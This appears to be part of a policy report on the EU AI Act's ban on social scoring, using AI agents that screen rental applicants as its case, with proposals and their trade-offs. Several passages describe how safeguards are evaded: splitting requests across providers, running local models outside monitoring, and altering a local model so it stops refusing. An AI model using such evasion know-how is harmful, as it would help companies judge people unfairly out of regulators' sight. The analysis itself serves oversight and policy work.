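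A good test for scoring would have to count both the legitimate requests a model refuses and the improper ones it answers. Researchers could write pairs of requests about the same applicant, one asking whether a reference is genuine and the other asking for a general verdict on character. The model should answer the first and refuse the second. Researchers would also need to run the test inside the products people use, with web search switched on.

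### What a gatekeeper can't see

Providers also look for misuse after a model has answered. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes both automated systems and human review. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access or suspend them. Mistral AI may automatically monitor use of its own servers.

These methods work best when the text itself shows the harm, but a banned request to assess someone's reliability can look the same as a harmless question. Suppose customers ask 100,000 questions about named people, and 1,000 of them are requests for banned assessments. A filter that catches 90% of the banned requests and wrongly stops 5% of the rest would block 900 banned requests and 4,950 harmless ones. About 85% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and a provider under pressure from customers would probably loosen the filter.

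A company can also split its request. It might ask for the applicant's posts in one chat and court records in another, then have an employee or a different provider's model compare them. Neither provider would see a complete assessment.

The provider could learn more by following what each customer does over time. A customer that asks about twenty applicants for every flat is easier to recognise than one that asks a single question. But the European Commission rules out general monitoring of deployers, and what it expects of a provider depends on how the provider supplies the system and what information the provider has about possible misuse. This limit on monitoring leaves rejected applicants with less protection, but without it, providers would have to inspect their customers' private business to stop companies from reading applicants' posts.

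### Models without a gatekeeper

None of this works if the letting company runs the model on its own computer. *VERA* (2026), which presents a tool for assessing AI systems against the AI Act, ran four freely available models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral locally with Ollama. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and there was not enough computing power to run the full set of tests. A letting company needs much less computing power, because it only has to process a few pages about each applicant.

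Contracts are hard to enforce against users who run a model on their own systems. Meta's policy binds people who download Llama 3, but Meta has to rely on reports of violations because the conversations never pass through its servers. Mistral AI's usage policy does not apply to its open-source models, or to products that customers run on their own infrastructure. Mistral AI may audit these customers once a year for compliance with its terms, but it must give ten business days' notice, during which a customer could delete many chats. Customers with a usage limit also send quarterly reports, but these contain figures such as the number of user licences, not questions or answers.

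The user can also alter a local model so that it stops refusing. The letting company is still a deployer and still has to answer access requests, but it now controls every record of the conversation. The agent still has to search the web, so a search engine or a website may have logged its visits. Some AI services identify themselves when they fetch a page, so a person with their own website could notice them, but a local agent can look like an ordinary browser. Applicants whose posts are on a large platform cannot see its logs in any case.

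### Testing from outside

Outsiders can look for scoring without access to the conversation. Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending employers and landlords applications that are the same except for one trait, such as a name that suggests a certain origin. If one version gets fewer invitations, the difference must come from that trait or from chance.

The same method can test an AI model directly, as in the research on trust scores for invented people. Researchers can cheaply repeat these tests thousands of times, but the tests show how a model responds to a description, not how a particular company uses the model.

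To detect social scoring, auditors would vary an applicant's record instead of their identity. They could send letting companies applications that list the same income and references and link to online profiles, half of which contain angry restaurant reviews. If the applicants with those reviews were invited less often, that would be evidence that an unrelated record leads to worse treatment, which is what a claimant under the ban most needs to show.

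Agents make the profiles harder to prepare. An agent that searches the whole web will find nothing else about an invented person, and may treat the lack of a history as suspicious. Auditors could create a history, but that would mean posting false reviews of real restaurants. They could avoid this by supplying links to pages they control, but the test would then miss whatever the agent would have found about a real applicant.

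They would also need many applications. Suppose 40% of applicants without the reviews get a viewing and 30% of those with them. Auditors would have to send about 360 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If the second rate were 35%, they would need nearly 1,500 of each. A large letting platform handles enough flats for such a test, but a company with a dozen flats does not. An audit could therefore show that the practice is common in a city without identifying any of the small companies responsible.

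Auditors who submit matched applications can find consistent bias against a group and a consistent penalty for the record they chose to vary. They will miss a penalty for something they didn't think to test, such as posting after midnight, and one-off errors, such as an agent confusing an applicant with a stranger of the same name. An access request is a better way to find a one-off error, if the company kept the agent's answer.

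An audit also cannot show whether AI was involved. An employee who searched for each applicant and disliked the reviews would produce the same pattern of refusals, and the EU ban does not cover that employee. A regulator could use the pattern to choose which companies to inspect, but it would need a log, an email or a witness to connect the refusals to an agent. Even a statistically convincing pattern would not prove that a particular applicant was refused the flat because of the reviews.

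## What changes to the rules have been proposed?

Most proposals would either restrict the data a scorer may use or help people find out that an AI system has assessed them. Parts of some proposals are already law for lenders or for high-risk systems, but none clearly protects a rejected tenant. The EU's official review of the AI Act's bans has not changed the ban on social scoring.

### The yearly review

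Article 112 of the AI Act requires a yearly review of the banned practices, and the first was due in August 2025. The European Commission missed that deadline, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission published its first report in May 2026.

Before considering a new ban, the European Commission wants evidence that a practice undermines fundamental rights or EU values and isn't addressed by existing bans or other EU laws. Of the 547 responses to its consultation, slightly more than 10% proposed additional bans. The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The only gap it identified concerned sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. According to Bertuzzi, lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban on sexual deepfakes in March.

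Some of the incidents involved algorithms that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud and led to unnecessary investigations. The Commission discussed these as uses of high-risk systems, not as social scoring. This suggests it expects the duties for high-risk systems to cover much of welfare scoring. However, it relied on short incident summaries, which would rarely show whether a system met every condition of the ban.

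Changing the list of bans takes a new law, but the Commission can itself add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within the list's eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already there. In *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), 114 civil society organisations asked for the list of bans to be just as easy to update. Lawmakers did not agree, which protects companies from sudden bans backed by very large fines but means a gap in the social scoring ban could take years to close. The next assessment is due in 2026.

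### A right to reasonable inferences

The most detailed proposal, Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), predates the AI Act. It argues that EU data protection law gives people some control over the data an organisation collects about them, but very little over the conclusions the organisation draws. The Court of Justice has said that people who want to challenge an assessment must rely on the laws for that field. A borrower can use consumer credit law, but a rejected tenant may have nothing comparable.

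The right would apply to "high-risk inferences". These either invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. "Unreliable" would usually qualify, because it is partly an opinion and partly a prediction. Before using such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
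- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this kind of decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

A good prediction would satisfy only the last requirement. A letting company that found a link between late-night posts and missed rent would still have to explain why it was acceptable to hold the posts against an applicant. Answering that tenants now expect such checks would not be enough because, as Wachter and Mittelstadt point out, a practice can become normal without being justified.

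Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right would not be limited to fully automated decisions.

From 2010, Germany's data protection law similarly required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred them from basing a prediction solely on someone's address. The law is no longer in force, but it shows that lawmakers can write such requirements into a statute. Brazil's AI bill originally included a right to contest decisions based on unreasonable inferences.

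People could also challenge an inference after an organisation had made it. Someone wrongly recorded as a homeowner can prove the mistake, but someone predicted to default on a loan in the next five years can't prove that they won't, so they would have to argue that the data were irrelevant, incomplete or unreliable. The organisation could consider the objection and keep its decision, which is a serious weakness for someone who needs a flat. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this because they want to preserve organisations' freedom to make their own judgements.

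Companies would probably also cite trade secrets to avoid explaining their models. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want organisations to decide alone what counts as "acceptable", and suggest making this assessment part of a data protection impact assessment if outsiders reviewed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the GDPR already requires impact assessments before high-risk processing, such as systematic profiling. The organisation has to consult the data protection authority if the remaining risk is high. Using this procedure would avoid creating a new one, but the authority would see few cases if companies rated their own risks as low.

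A more basic objection is that someone who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over anything inferred from it. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, a philosophy paper, discusses this as the "Inference Principle". On this view, a landlord who reads a public restaurant review and concludes that its author is quarrelsome has not invaded anyone's privacy. Even if that is right, it could still be unfair for the landlord to refuse the author a flat, so a right to reasonable inferences could rest on fairness instead of privacy.

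### Closed lists of permitted data

Lawmakers could instead list the data that organisations may use for each kind of decision. For tenancies, the list might contain income, references from earlier landlords and court judgments for unpaid rent. Using any other data would be illegal, even if it predicted missed payments well.

This proposal is modelled on existing law, especially the EU's consumer credit rules. Those rules only partly settle which data lenders may use. They bar data from social networks, but they also refer to a borrower's "financial and economic circumstances", which lenders can interpret in different ways. ARTICLE 19 has similarly called for limits on what counts as related data under the AI Act.

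A closed list would make violations much easier to prove. Under the present ban, an investigator has to show that restaurant reviews have no apparent connection with renting a flat, and may have to rerun the agent to see whether the reviews influenced its answer. With a closed list, the investigator would only need a log showing that the agent used the reviews to assess the applicant.

A list of permitted data can be too broad to work, as with the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI, whose 17 categories excluded almost nothing. Each industry would also press lawmakers to add the data it prefers.

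A short list can also exclude evidence that would help an applicant. Someone who has just moved to a country may have no local references or credit history, and might want to offer a record of years of rent payments abroad. The list could allow applicants to volunteer such records, but landlords might then come to expect them from everyone.

### Telling people that AI assessed them

The 114 civil society organisations wanted anyone affected by a high-risk system to be told that it was in use, who operated it and for what purpose, and that they could ask for an explanation. From December 2027, the Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform people. The organisations also wanted a right to an explanation of any decision made with the help of an AI system covered by the Act, high-risk or not, but lawmakers did not adopt a right that broad.

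The transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026 require chatbot users to be told that they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission explains. They therefore entitle the letting company's employee to know that the agent is a machine, but they do not give the applicant it assesses a right to know that it was used.

Adding tenant screening to the high-risk list would be the quickest way to close this gap. Respondents to the Commission's consultation raised the issue, and the Commission could make the change without a new law if it found enough evidence of risk. Applicants would then be entitled to notice and explanations, and companies would have to keep logs.

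A duty to notify does little if every company puts the same sentence in its application form, because people who need a flat will sign it, much as they accept cookies on websites. Notice would be more useful after a refusal, if it named the AI system and listed the sources the system had used. A dishonest company could still say nothing, as it can under the GDPR's existing duty to tell people when it has collected their data from other sources.

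### A safeguards test for general-purpose systems

The test in the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes could be adapted to clarify what providers must do about social scoring, though nobody appears to have formally proposed this. The adapted rule might prohibit supplying a general-purpose system if banned judgements of people were a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design, and the provider had not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

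In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) explain why they favoured such a test for deepfakes. They argue that a provider cannot reasonably be liable for every conceivable use of its product, because users constantly find new ways around safeguards. They would instead hold providers liable for inadequate safeguards, and require regular testing and a way for users to report weaknesses. A company that removed the safeguards from another company's model would be responsible for the result.

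The European Union's deepfake rule exempts deployers who make banned images by accident. If lawmakers copied that exemption into the scoring ban, it would protect a letting company whose AI agent ranked applicants without being asked. They would do better to copy only the part of the rule that covers providers.

They would also need a way to test whether safeguards work. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a data set for testing safety filters, already has a social scoring category. In one example, the technology chief of CitizenRank, an invented start-up, asks for help with an algorithm that sorts citizens into classes such as "highly trustworthy". A filter can detect that request from its wording. "Is this applicant reliable?" is much harder to classify, because the question might be about a reference or about ten years of the applicant's posts. A provider could therefore pass a test made up of requests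 like CitizenRank's and still sell an agent that judges tenants.

Enforcement would depend on the same understaffed authorities as the present ban does. While lawmakers were still working on the deepfake ban, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that even the authorities already appointed had limited powers until their countries passed national laws.

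### Rules for agents

*Regulating AI Agents* criticizes the AI Act in ways that apply to social scoring, though scoring is not its main subject. The paper argues that rules built around separate models or systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when agents operate in the real world. An agent's maker can test it before release, but the agent combines the applicant's posts with the company's question and emails only when someone uses it.

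Regulators would therefore need to check what agents do after release, as well as how their makers designed them. These later checks could reveal repeated judgements of tenants that an inspection before release would miss, but they would also require access to conversations that contain business secrets and other people's personal data. Inspecting samples from companies that make many housing decisions would be less intrusive than watching every user.

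The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would loosen the rules by making it easier for companies to automate decisions needed for a contract, such as whether to accept a tenant.

### A ban without exceptions

During the drafting of the AI Act, the EDPB and EDPS (2021), the EU's data protection authorities, called for a ban on "any type of social scoring". The 114 organisations wanted a somewhat narrower ban that would cover harmful social profiling already in use in Europe, apply to private companies, and omit the words "over a certain period of time" and "trustworthiness". Lawmakers extended the ban to companies and dropped "trustworthiness", but kept the time condition.

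Removing that condition now would be a modest change. It would settle whether one quick query by an agent can count as social scoring. The Commission already reads the condition as referring to the data, so removing it would mainly prevent a court from reading it differently.

Banning every evaluation of people's behaviour would be far more drastic. A bank could no longer use AI to consider whether a borrower had repaid earlier loans. Kazakhstan's ban is this broad if read literally, but it allows other laws to permit scoring. The EU would probably need similar exceptions, and industries would then lobby over those rather than the wording of the ban.

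### What tighter rules could cost

Scoring can help people who have no conventional credit record. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. They predicted who would pay from details such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase. These details alone ranked customers slightly better than a credit bureau score did, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. Adding them to the bureau score raised the AUC to 0.736. This means that if the shop compared one customer who paid with one who didn't, it would rank them correctly about five more times in every hundred than with the bureau score alone. The method also worked for customers without a bureau score.

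A closed list would probably exclude many of those details, and some might already count as unrelated data under the EU ban. Part of the harm would fall on customers whom the shop could otherwise have trusted. But a customer with an old phone who shops at night and always pays would be better off under the stricter rule.

The American lender Upstart considers education and employment as well as credit history. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. The figures came from Upstart's own analysis and compare only two models, so they do not show how Upstart's model would compare with a careful loan officer.

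There is also evidence that predictions can improve on human judgement. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York bail records to simulate releasing defendants according to predicted risk. It estimated that this could cut crime, defined to include missing a court date, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In practice, courts might not follow the predictions. The predictions also relied mainly on criminal records and the current charge, which are clearly related to the bail decision, so the result doesn't support letting judges use unrelated data.

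The evidence on fraud is weaker. France's family benefits agency has not shown how much fraud its suspicion scores help it find, and Amsterdam's welfare model did no better than caseworkers.

These benefits are a good reason not to ban all scoring. They are a weaker reason to allow general judgements of character, because the successful models predicted specific outcomes that researchers could later check. Prejudice among landlords is a real problem, but a company that wants to replace a landlord's judgement with an agent's should first show that the agent does better.

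### What would change for the letting company?

The table shows how each proposed change would apply to the company that refused an applicant after its agent read, among other things, restaurant reviews and a forum question about ending a lease.

| Change | Effect on the company | Would the result change? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | It must justify its data and show that the verdict is reliable | Probably, if the company uses the agent at scale |
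| Closed list | It may not use the reviews or the forum question | Yes, the assessment would clearly be illegal |
| Notice after a refusal | It must disclose the agent and its sources | The refusal would stand, but the applicant could challenge it |
| Safeguards test for providers | Its agent might refuse to judge the applicant | Only if the safeguards worked |
| Monitoring of agents | A regulator might find its queries | Probably not in time for this applicant |
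| Ban without the time condition | It would lose its best defence | Only if a court would otherwise have accepted that defence |
| Ban on all AI scoring | It could not use AI to evaluate applicants at all | Yes, but checks of rent arrears would also be illegal |

Under a right to reasonable inferences, the company would struggle to show that the agent's verdict was reliable, because nobody has tested such verdicts against how tenants later behaved. A company with only a few flats might avoid having to show this by arguing that it did not use the agent at scale. Even if the company had to answer the applicant's objections, it could still refuse the applicant afterwards.

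A closed list and a notice after refusal would work best together. The list would bar the agent from using the reviews, and the applicant would learn from the notice if the agent had used them anyway. The applicant might still lose the flat to someone with a higher income or better references.

An employee could still search for the applicant's name, read the same reviews and reject the applicant without using AI. No change to the AI Act would prevent that. A closed list in tenancy law could, because it would apply to the company's decision regardless of whether a person or an AI agent gathered the information.
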